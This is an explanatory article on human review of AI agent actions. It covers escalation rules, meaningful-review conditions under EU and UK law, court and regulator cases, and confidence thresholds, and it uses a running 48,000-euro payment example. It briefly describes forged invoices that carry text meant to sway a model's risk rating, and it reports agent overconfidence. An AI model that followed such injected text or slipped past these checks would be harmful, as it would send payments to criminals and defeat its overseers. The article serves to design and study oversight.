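# Human review of AI agent decisions: escalation, meaningful review and proof that it took place

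## How an agent's decision reaches a person

In human review of AI agent decisions, a person approves, changes or rejects an agent's proposed action before the agent takes it. Companies use it for agents that pay invoices, edit files, settle insurance claims or run commands on a computer. It resembles older office controls, such as the second signature on a large cheque, except that software now drafts the decisions and may produce thousands a day.

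An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, not only by producing text. The AI developer Anthropic uses nearly the same definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models. Most current agents are built around a language model, which by itself can only write. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides the whole system into four parts: the model; the "harness", which is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, permissions and approval steps; the environment that the actions change; and the person or institution that delegates the work.

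An action is one concrete step that an agent proposes or takes, with all its details. It is usually a tool call, in which the model writes the name of a tool and the values to use with it, and the harness reads that text and runs the tool. For a payment, the model might name a payment tool and give a supplier number, an amount and a bank account. The money moves only when the harness carries out the call, so developers can insert a pause before that happens. OpenAI's developer guide gives the example of an agent that cancels customer orders. The developer marks the cancellation tool as needing approval. The model can still call the tool, but the run then stops until a person answers.

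*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives the standard reasons for pausing an agent for human review: its errors can be damaging or irreversible, checks on finished output miss some of them, and testers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, add that the agent's instructions often leave out facts that decide whether an action is right, so a more capable model would not solve the problem. This argument is strong where only the person who set the task knows what they wanted, but weaker where the agent can look up the missing fact.

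### One payment, step by step

A company's agent might handle 2,000 supplier payments a day. One is for 48,000 euros, to a supplier whose bank details have just changed. The supplier may have switched banks, or a criminal may have posed as the supplier and sent a new account number, which is a familiar kind of invoice fraud. The company's three reviewers have 1,260 working minutes a day between them, and a careful review takes 7 minutes, so they can carefully review 180 payments a day, or 9% of the total. If they reviewed all 2,000, they would have about 38 seconds for each.

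*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm AWS, warns against sending every action to a person, which produces rubber-stamp approvals, and against sending none, which leaves the agent without limits. Most of the 2,000 payments will have to go out without human review, so there has to be a way to pick the ones a person should see first.

The agent reads the invoice, matches it to an order and proposes paying the supplier 48,000 euros at the new account number. Before the payment call runs, a rule checks whether it needs a person's approval. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets developers list the tools that need approval and attach a test on the details of each call. The company paying the invoice could stop payments above a certain amount, or to a recently changed account, and let the rest through. AWS advises developers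 to make this decision with fixed logic, not with a language model that has read the same documents as the agent, because a forged invoice can contain text that leads a model to rate the payment as low-risk. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, lists payments, permanent deletions and outgoing messages among the irreversible actions for which organisations might require approval.

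If the rule catches the payment, the harness suspends the agent and saves its state so the run can later continue from the same point. Handing a decision from the agent to a human reviewer before the action runs is called escalation. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes it as routing the decision to a higher authority and resuming only when that authority responds. Tallam also identifies the "action commit", when the call leaves the system, as the last point at which anyone can block the action without having to undo it. Undoing a bank transfer requires asking another bank to return the money, which may no longer be in the account.

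Small details of how an agent is suspended can make the review ineffective. In LangChain's software, the test that decides whether a call needs approval runs again when the agent resumes. If the call no longer needs approval, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected it. LangChain therefore tells developers that the test must give the same result both times. Suppose the company's rule were "stop if the bank details changed in the past 24 hours". A reviewer could reject the 48,000 euro payment the following afternoon, and it would still go through because the 24 hours had passed.

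Meanwhile, the reviewer receives an evidence packet, which is everything the company's system supplies about the escalated action. AWS recommends storing the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the relevant data and the possible consequences before notifying anyone, and arranging them so that the facts most important to the decision stand out. In this case, those would probably be the old and new account numbers and the message that asked for the change.

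The reviewer can then approve the payment, edit it (by restoring the old account number, say) or reject it with a reason, which goes back to the model. In case nobody answers, AWS advises developers to set a time limit, after which the request passes to someone else or the system falls back on a safe default, typically blocking the operation.

The harness makes the payment if the reviewer approves or edits it, but not if the reviewer rejects it. Either way, the system should keep a record. AWS lists what to include: the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation to another person. An ordinary database entry is easy to alter afterwards, but two standard cryptographic tools make alteration easier to detect.

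A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, but if one digit of the account number in a payment request changes, the hash is completely different. With a sound formula, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. So an auditor who holds the hash of the original request can tell whether the request on file is still the original, provided that nobody could tamper with the auditor's copy of the hash.

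A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make for a given piece of data, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the reviewer signs the payment request and someone later changes the amount, the check fails. A valid signature shows that somebody with the key signed exactly that request, but not that they read it.

### Approval, supervision, inspection and appeal

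The phrase "human in the loop" covers several arrangements that give a person very different amounts of power over the 48,000 euros. Approval before the action, as just described, is the strictest.

Under supervision, a person watches the agent work and interrupts when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, move toward this approach with experience. Newer users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session users do so in more than 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to about 9% (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, not as neglect, and argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company also concedes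 that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test it before they release it. Payments are harder to supervise, because someone watching 2,000 of them over an eight-hour day would see about four a minute and would have to spot a bad one before it was sent.

Inspection happens after the work is finished. A developer reads the code that an agent wrote, or an auditor samples last month's payments. IMDA describes a company, Dayos, whose agent resolves password resets and similar requests with no engineer involved, while a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. Dayos accepts this because its staff can reverse all of those actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that inspecting a coding agent's code can miss harm, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in that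 code.

An appeal starts with someone outside the process, such as a supplier who never received the money or a patient whose insurer refused a claim. Zhu and Cai distinguish these affected people from whoever delegated the task and from the operator who approves or monitors it. Affected people may have had no say in the delegation or the oversight, so they need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy.

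Approval counts as review of a decision because a specific person is given a specific decision while it is still open. An appeal also counts, although it comes after the decision has taken effect and may only be able to reverse it or compensate for it. Supervision alone does not count, because a person watching a stream of actions reviews one only when they stop to examine it. Whether inspection counts depends on its timing. If a draft contract has no force until an inspector releases it, the inspection is an approval. An audit of payments that have already gone out checks how well the agent works, but it comes too late to stop any of those payments.

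### How common human checking is

Surveys of deployed agents tend to combine these arrangements, so their headline figures need careful reading. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed agent builders between July and October 2025 and analysed answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most 10 and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% said that people check the outputs.

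Neither number is a rate of approval. A person who "intervenes" after ten steps may only be typing the next instruction, and the 74% includes experts who judge sample answers during development. In some of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, people do approve the agent's decisions. In one, the agent recommends actions to keep computer systems running and engineers carry them out. The researchers caution against treating their figures as fixed rates, and agents have been working for longer stretches since. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

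Anthropic also used its own model to classify nearly a million tool calls made by customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, which is an upper bound because the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Some involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. That is reassuring about agents on average, but much less so about an agent that only sends money.

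Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in April 2026 and found that 15 of them could ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent runs. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, without aiming for a representative sample. Of these, 63% said they require approval or warnings before risky actions, but 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely, and only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do. Even among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% often approve some type of action without looking closely.

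Managers at large companies report still less checking. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), more than half of 3,600 business decision-makers said their teams' AI can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. The question also covered chatbots and prediction software, and the answers reflect what managers believe about their own teams. The consulting firm EY asked specifically about agents. In its *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 41% of 1,754 business and government leaders said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% said they let agents initiate financial transactions. 52% monitor most or all of their agents in real time. Among the 6% of organisations with the fullest controls, 54%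 trust agents to carry out financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest.

These surveys count approvals, features and permissions, but none measured whether the person who approved a payment could have stopped a bad one, or would have. In the company's log, an approval of the 48,000 euros looks the same whether the reviewer spent 7 minutes on the phone to the supplier or left the request open for 7 minutes and then clicked approve. This leaves two questions, whether the review had a real chance of changing the outcome and whether an outsider, who may have no right to see the payment, can check that the review happened.

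## What law and research require of a meaningful review

A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. In a nominal review, the log shows an approval, but the reviewer either could not affect the outcome or made no attempt to.

Regulators and researchers set slightly different conditions for a meaningful review. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also tells organisations to allow enough time for the review. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in *Meaningful human involvement*,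 adds competence and expects the review to happen before the decision takes effect. A review can be worthless even if it meets all but one of these conditions.

### Six conditions, and a payment that fails each

Suppose the reviewer of the 48,000 euro payment has 7 minutes, good training and a working reject button, and lacks only information. The screen shows the supplier's name, the amount and an account number, but not that the number is new, and the reviewer cannot open the supplier's file. The payment looks like every earlier one to that supplier, so the reviewer approves it. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance, as described in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. Here those would include whether the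 supplier itself says it has changed banks.

If the screen showed both account numbers and the supplier's phone number, but the reviewer had only 38 seconds, they could notice the change but would not have time to phone the supplier about it. Each payment would get 38 seconds if the company's three reviewers had to check all 2,000. How much time is enough depends on the judgement involved. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving is quicker than deciding whether the driver is committing an offence.

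A reviewer with the facts and the time can still lack competence. For example, the reviewer may see that the account has changed and decide to check, but call the number printed on the letter that announced the change. The criminal who wrote the letter then confirms it. Training can also be lacking when reviewers assess the risk of violence. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner, but according to the EDPS, they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores.

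Suppose instead that the reviewer calls the right number and learns that the supplier never changed banks. The reviewer has no authority to stop the payment, because the software only accepts a comment and then sends the money anyway. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but it similarly had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

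Independence means that the reviewer can use that authority without being penalised for it. In this version the reject button works, but the company ranks reviewers by how many payments they clear and marks them down when a supplier complains of a delay. A reviewer with doubts approves the payment because a late payment will count against them and a fraud probably will not. The EDPS describes two public schemes that went wrong in this way. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had targets for the number of notices issued, and many processed them without proper review.

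Pressure can be implicit. The EDPS also cites field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

The sixth condition is that the review must take place before the decision takes effect. Suppose the agent sends the transfer at nine in the morning, and at two in the afternoon a reviewer calls the supplier and uncovers the fraud. Even with the training, time, information and full power to reject the payment, the reviewer is too late to stop it. The discovery may still help the company recover the money or fix the agent.

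Even a reviewer who meets all six conditions can approve a system's output without properly checking it. The ICO describes a hiring manager whose software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked on each one. One likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

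A reviewer who almost always agrees with the system may still be reviewing its decisions properly. If 2 in every 1,000 escalated payments are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 998, only two fewer than someone who approves everything without checking. In 2019 the ICO told organisations to look for reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

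### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Most of the law on this question covers decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. An agent that rejects patients' insurance claims could easily fall under the article. The 48,000 euro payment probably would not, because the GDPR protects people and most suppliers paid that much are companies.

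As Rijo (2026) sets out in *Explaining automated decision-making*, an organisation may take such decisions automatically if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person keeps the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision.

Outside those exceptions, whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token, and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Otherwise, any company could avoid the article by having an employee click to approve each decision. The authorities also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not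 anyone complains. Rijo reports that the European Commission has since tried to change that reading. Member states have agreed on a position on amending the GDPR but must still negotiate it with the European Parliament, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

The UK, by contrast, has permitted most significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026, as long as organisations tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The *Data Protection Act 2018* now has the same wording for law enforcement and lets ministers, with Parliament's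 approval, declare that particular kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

This gives organisations a reason to overstate their reviews, because they do not owe people these safeguards if they can claim meaningful human involvement. If a manager rejected a job applicant at a glance and the organisation called that a meaningful review, the applicant would lose the right to contest the decision as an automated one.

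The ICO set out its interpretation of the new test on 31 March 2026, in draft guidance titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), a summary from the law firm Burges Salmon, says the draft requires a reviewer to look at every decision about a person while it can still be changed. For each one, the reviewer must be able to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. Spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record how and when the reviewer was involved.

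The rule against spot checks matters a great deal for agents. The paying company can carefully review 9% of its 2,000 payments. If these were decisions about people, such as benefit payments, reviewing that 9% would not change the legal status of the other 91%. The company could still automate those under UK law, but it would have to provide the safeguards for each significant decision. It also could not count its staff's work designing the agent as human involvement. Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, notes that the draft excludes such work because it takes place before there is any particular decision to influence.

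The ICO also engaged with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that many decisions were solely automated in practice, often because managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. A successful applicant might get a meaningful review while a rejected applicant in the same hiring round gets only a nominal one. This is a reason to doubt the survey figures in the ICO's impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), where 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs and 67% say they check them significantly.

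The American privacy group EPIC objected in comments to the ICO that its guidance left a "massive loophole" for decisions in which a human merely presses a button. The ICO has formally closed it, since applying a system's output without considering whether it is right counts as no human involvement. But the person affected rarely knows how long anyone spent on their case, so proving that a review was meaningful still depends heavily on what the organisation can show.

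The guidance was not yet final in August 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO had promised the final version for that summer, and that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September. The regulator has asked for evidence on AI agents for the code by 20 November, including how companies log what agents do and who is legally responsible for them (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

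### California, the AI Act and the EDPS definition

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making in July 2025, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare, where a business uses a system's output without human involvement. They define human involvement more exactly than European law does. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The definition does not mention independence or time, though a reviewer would struggle to show much analysis in 38 seconds.

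The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as its use. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A well-designed screen could satisfy Article 14 even if the reviewer clicked through every case without reading it, but those decisions would be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

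These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. They would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that only pays suppliers' invoices.

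The EDPS definition is more demanding than any of these laws, although the EDPS presents it as technical analysis, not legal interpretation. Under this definition, oversight is meaningful if people are actively involved and their involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. A conscientious reviewer who has every power and spends 7 minutes on each case would fail this test if the decisions came out no better. The test is hard to apply to a single case, because approving a payment that was already correct improves nothing, so it makes more sense to apply it to a review process over many decisions. Suppose the company's reviewers check 180 payments in a day, stop the one fraud among them and wrongly block 20 honest payments. Whether they have improved the decisions depends on how much harm a fraud does compared with a delay, and nobody can work that out without first measuring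 how often reviewers catch bad payments.

### Disputes over nominal review

Uber has gone to court over this question twice in the Netherlands. In the first case, drivers sued because the company had deactivated their accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that the staff's part in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

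The second case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The French regulator, CNIL, describes the finding in *Automated decisions* (2026) as a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber's system blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed. It says that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If the last claim is true, the most serious part of the finding is wrong. It does much less to answer the finding on temporary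 suspensions, because drivers lose income as soon as their accounts are blocked and a later review can't prevent that.

In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had taken the decision. Similar reasoning could apply to agents that only make recommendations. If an insurer's staff nearly always follow an outside company's claims agent, that company may fall under Article 22, even though the insurer's employees enter every final decision.

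*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a joint investigation by The Capitol Forum and ProPublica, describes a system at the American health insurer that flagged claims where the treatment did not match Cigna's list for the diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Doctors have more competence and formal authority than most reviewers, but they could not use either in that time. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. That answers a charge of withholding treatment, but not the charge that doctors signed medical judgements they had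 not made.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

The cases so far suggest that organisations should review decisions properly, but Ben Green doubts that this would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. All rely on people being able to tell when the algorithm is wrong. Green argues from experiments that people mostly cannot: they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and sometimes add their own biases. Explanations of the algorithm's output do not reliably help.

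Green's second step is to argue that if everyone wrongly believes oversight works, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the official who checks it. The oversight rule then makes the algorithm look legitimate and lets both the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. The EDPS shares this worry and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked both the time and the understanding of the system to challenge it.

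Reviewers may fail because they had poor conditions or because the task is impossible. Lisanne Bainbridge took the second view in a 1983 paper on industrial automation, arguing that a company automates a job because the machine does it better, then asks a person to check the machine. Her argument is persuasive when the reviewer has to judge the same data again, as when an official checks a predicted risk of reoffending that nobody can verify that day. It is less persuasive for the changed bank account, because the reviewer can phone the supplier and learn a fact that the agent did not have. Green's evidence comes largely from tasks like the official's, so it may understate how well people could review payments.

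The conditions that the EDPS takes from Sterz and colleagues offer a partial reply. Poland's advisers had heavy workloads, little training and managers who discouraged overrides, so their record is weak evidence of what well-supported advisers could have done. Still, better conditions might not have been enough. A more convincing reply is to test oversight before relying on it, which is close to what Green proposes. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would have a chance to examine and approve both. A company could run a smaller version of this test before it lets its agent pay anyone, by checking how many planted frauds its reviewers stop. If they stop few, the company needs another safeguard or a narrower job for the agent. The records that the ICO's draft calls for would not show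 whether oversight works, because they document that a person took part but not how many errors that person catches.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot stop bad actions may still be held responsible for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

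A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows both the force of the idea and its limits. An Uber test car was driving itself when it struck and killed a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was watching a television show on her phone. American crash investigators faulted her distraction and also found that Uber had not done enough to keep its safety drivers attentive. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber. She bore some of the blame, but Uber had given one person the dull task of watching a car that usually drove itself, which predictably leads to lapses of attention.

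An office reviewer can be in a worse position despite having done nothing wrong. If the 48,000 euros go to a criminal, the log contains the name of whoever approved the payment. It may not show that they had only 38 seconds, or that the screen left out the old account number. The six conditions are a fairer way to assign responsibility. A reviewer who had all of them and clicked without reading should answer for the approval. If the company withheld one, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the queue, set the targets or chose what the screen showed.

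## Deciding which actions to escalate

The company in the running example can carefully review 180 of its 2,000 daily payments, and it must choose them before anyone knows which are bad. Developers build two kinds of rule to make this choice. A fixed rule escalates certain types of action, such as permanent deletions or payments over 10,000 euros. An estimated-risk rule escalates an action of any type if its estimated chance of being right is too low.

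### Fixed rules and estimated risk

Most fixed rules cover irreversible actions, payments above a limit, or steps outside the user's task. These rules give consistent results, and auditors can read them. As a baseline, AWS suggests letting agents read data freely, requiring one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes, and setting stricter conditions for riskier ones such as payments. It also advises developers to consider the circumstances of a request, such as the time of day or a recent anomaly.

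The weakness of a fixed escalation rule is that its author has to foresee the danger. If the rule sends only payments above 10,000 euros to a reviewer, a forged invoice for 9,500 is paid without review, and criminals who learn the limit can stay below it. The same rule holds up a 12,000 euro rent payment that has gone to the same landlord every month for years.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) shows that a crude rule can score well on a benchmark while missing important differences between cases. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios in which an agent may act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that searches the text for certain phrases and risky words. The rule agreed with human judges more often than eight of ten language models did. But it gave different answers in only 9 of the 48 pairs of scenarios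 that differed in one important feature, such as whether a deletion was permanent.

Users also weaken fixed rules for convenience. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had let its coding agent run every command beginning with "python", which covers almost any program the agent might write. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations but tells developers to limit each one to a specific command or resource.

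An estimated-risk rule could catch the 9,500 euro invoice if something looked odd, such as the supplier billing twice in a week. The estimate might be the agent's own stated confidence or come from a separate model trained on past payments. Either way, the rule misses mistakes that receive a low risk estimate. For example, the agent might accept a forged letter about a supplier's new bank details. The supplier exists, the invoice matches an order and the account number matches the letter, so the agent can rate the payment 99.9% likely to be right and send the money to a criminal.

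Because the two kinds of rule fail on different cases, developers often combine them so that either can stop an action. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents to contact people, has an agent request human help when its confidence falls below a set level, when the action is irreversible, or when it is stuck in a loop or has run out of steps. With combined rules, a rule about changed bank details would stop the 48,000 euro payment however confident the agent was. Combining rules also leads to more escalations, since each new trigger adds false alarms.

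Pochampally's results suggest writing fixed rules for escalating high-stakes or irreversible actions. When the user had not asked for the proposed action, all ten models were less likely to take it, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making an action irreversible had a smaller effect, of 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes had an effect of 0 to 65 points. Each figure rests on only three families of scenario, so the exact sizes mean little. Still, it would be risky to rely on a model to notice by itself that a payment is large or final. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written policies, they applied them correctly at least 97% of the time.

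### When a review is worth its cost

An estimated-risk rule needs a cut-off, and a short calculation supplies one. Let p be the probability that the agent's proposed action is right, c_l the cost of a review and c_w the cost of a wrong action. Assume for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Escalating then costs c_l, whether or not the action was right. Acting without review costs nothing if the action is right and c_w if it is wrong, which averages out at (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating is cheaper when

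c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which is the same as p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side, 1 − c_l/c_w, is the escalation threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other if the agent's probability estimates are accurate.

Suppose a review costs 20 euros and the company loses the whole sum if it pays a criminal. The threshold is 1 − 20/2,000 = 0.99 for a 2,000 euro payment and 1 − 20/48,000, or about 0.9996, for the 48,000 euro payment. If the agent is 99.5% likely to be right, the smaller payment has an expected loss of 10 euros and should go out without review. The larger one has an expected loss of 240 euros, so it should go to a reviewer.

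The 20 euros should include more than the reviewer's wages. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents working on long tasks with incomplete instructions, lists three drawbacks of interrupting someone: the interruption itself, the delay while the work waits, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. A higher review cost lowers the threshold, so the agent escalates fewer actions.

A threshold of 0.9996 allows one error in 2,400 payments. Few companies could check whether an agent's estimates are that accurate, because even 2,400 past payments of this kind would contain only about one error. It is simpler to review all very large payments, using the formula to set the minimum amount. If the agent gets 2 payments in 1,000 wrong and nothing distinguishes the bad ones in advance, the expected loss is 0.2% of the amount, which exceeds the cost of a review for payments above 10,000 euros. A company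 that knows the agent's overall error rate but cannot estimate the risk of each payment can therefore apply the cost rule as a spending limit.

The formula also doesn't account for the number of reviewers. If it picks out 400 payments a day, the company can't review them all carefully. The company can instead decide what share to escalate and set the threshold to match. *LEASH* (2026) does this in a system that passes computer tasks from a weaker agent to a stronger one, with one check at the start of the task and another at each action. The system only needs to rank cases by how doubtful they are, without knowing the exact probability of error. But a company that always escalates the riskiest 180 payments a day will let at least 120 forged invoices through without review on a day when criminals send 300.

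These ideas are older than language-model agents. In selective prediction, which Geifman and El-Yaniv applied to deep neural networks in 2017, a classifier declines to answer when its confidence is too low. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues studied in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, sends the declined cases to an expert. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) explains that learning to defer also trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, so the classifier can concentrate on the cases it will keep. If the expert is always right and every review costs the same, the best deferral rule is the threshold above. If the expert makes mistakes, the rule must also account for which cases the expert gets wrong.

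### Calibration and overconfidence

The threshold only works if the agent's probabilities are well calibrated. Among the actions it rates 99% likely to be right, for example, about 99% should be right.

Suppose instead that the agent overestimates every probability by the same amount, μ. It escalates when p + μ is below the threshold, or equivalently when p is below the threshold minus μ. With an overestimate of 5 percentage points, the effective threshold for a 2,000 euro payment drops from 0.99 to 0.94. The agent then sends payments with an expected loss of up to 120 euros to avoid a 20 euro review. For a 48,000 euro payment, the expected loss can reach about 2,420 euros. An agent that underestimates by 5 points never gives a probability above 95%, so it escalates every 2,000 euro payment, including those that are certain to be right.

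Real errors are often much larger than 5 points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model examined each finished solution and estimated the chance that it worked. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77% and 22% of the solutions worked. With Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 61% and 27%.

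A developer with enough past results can correct this kind of bias. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical adjustment reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it did not help separate good solutions from bad ones. Given one solution that worked and one that failed, the three models rated the working one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An agent that answers "35%" for every task could be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing what to escalate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found stated confidence too high with all three methods it tested, but judged the scores useful for ranking cases.

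Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration by telling the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. With GPT-5.2-Codex, this only lowered every estimate by about the same amount. With the other two models, it lowered estimates more for solutions that failed than for those that succeeded, though the samples were too small to rule out chance. Tracking an agent's confidence during the task helped little, because estimates usually fell as the work went on, and fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

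Correcting the bias requires past cases with known outcomes, and escalation makes these hard to collect. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) examines a system that learns whether a model's answer was right only when an expert reviews it, so the wrong answers it accepts go undetected. The company will learn of some mistakes without a review, because an unpaid supplier will eventually complain, but it may never discover a duplicate payment. It could use some of its 180 daily reviews to check a random sample of the payments it would otherwise let through, which would show how often the agent is wrong when it is confident.

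### How eight models decide when to escalate

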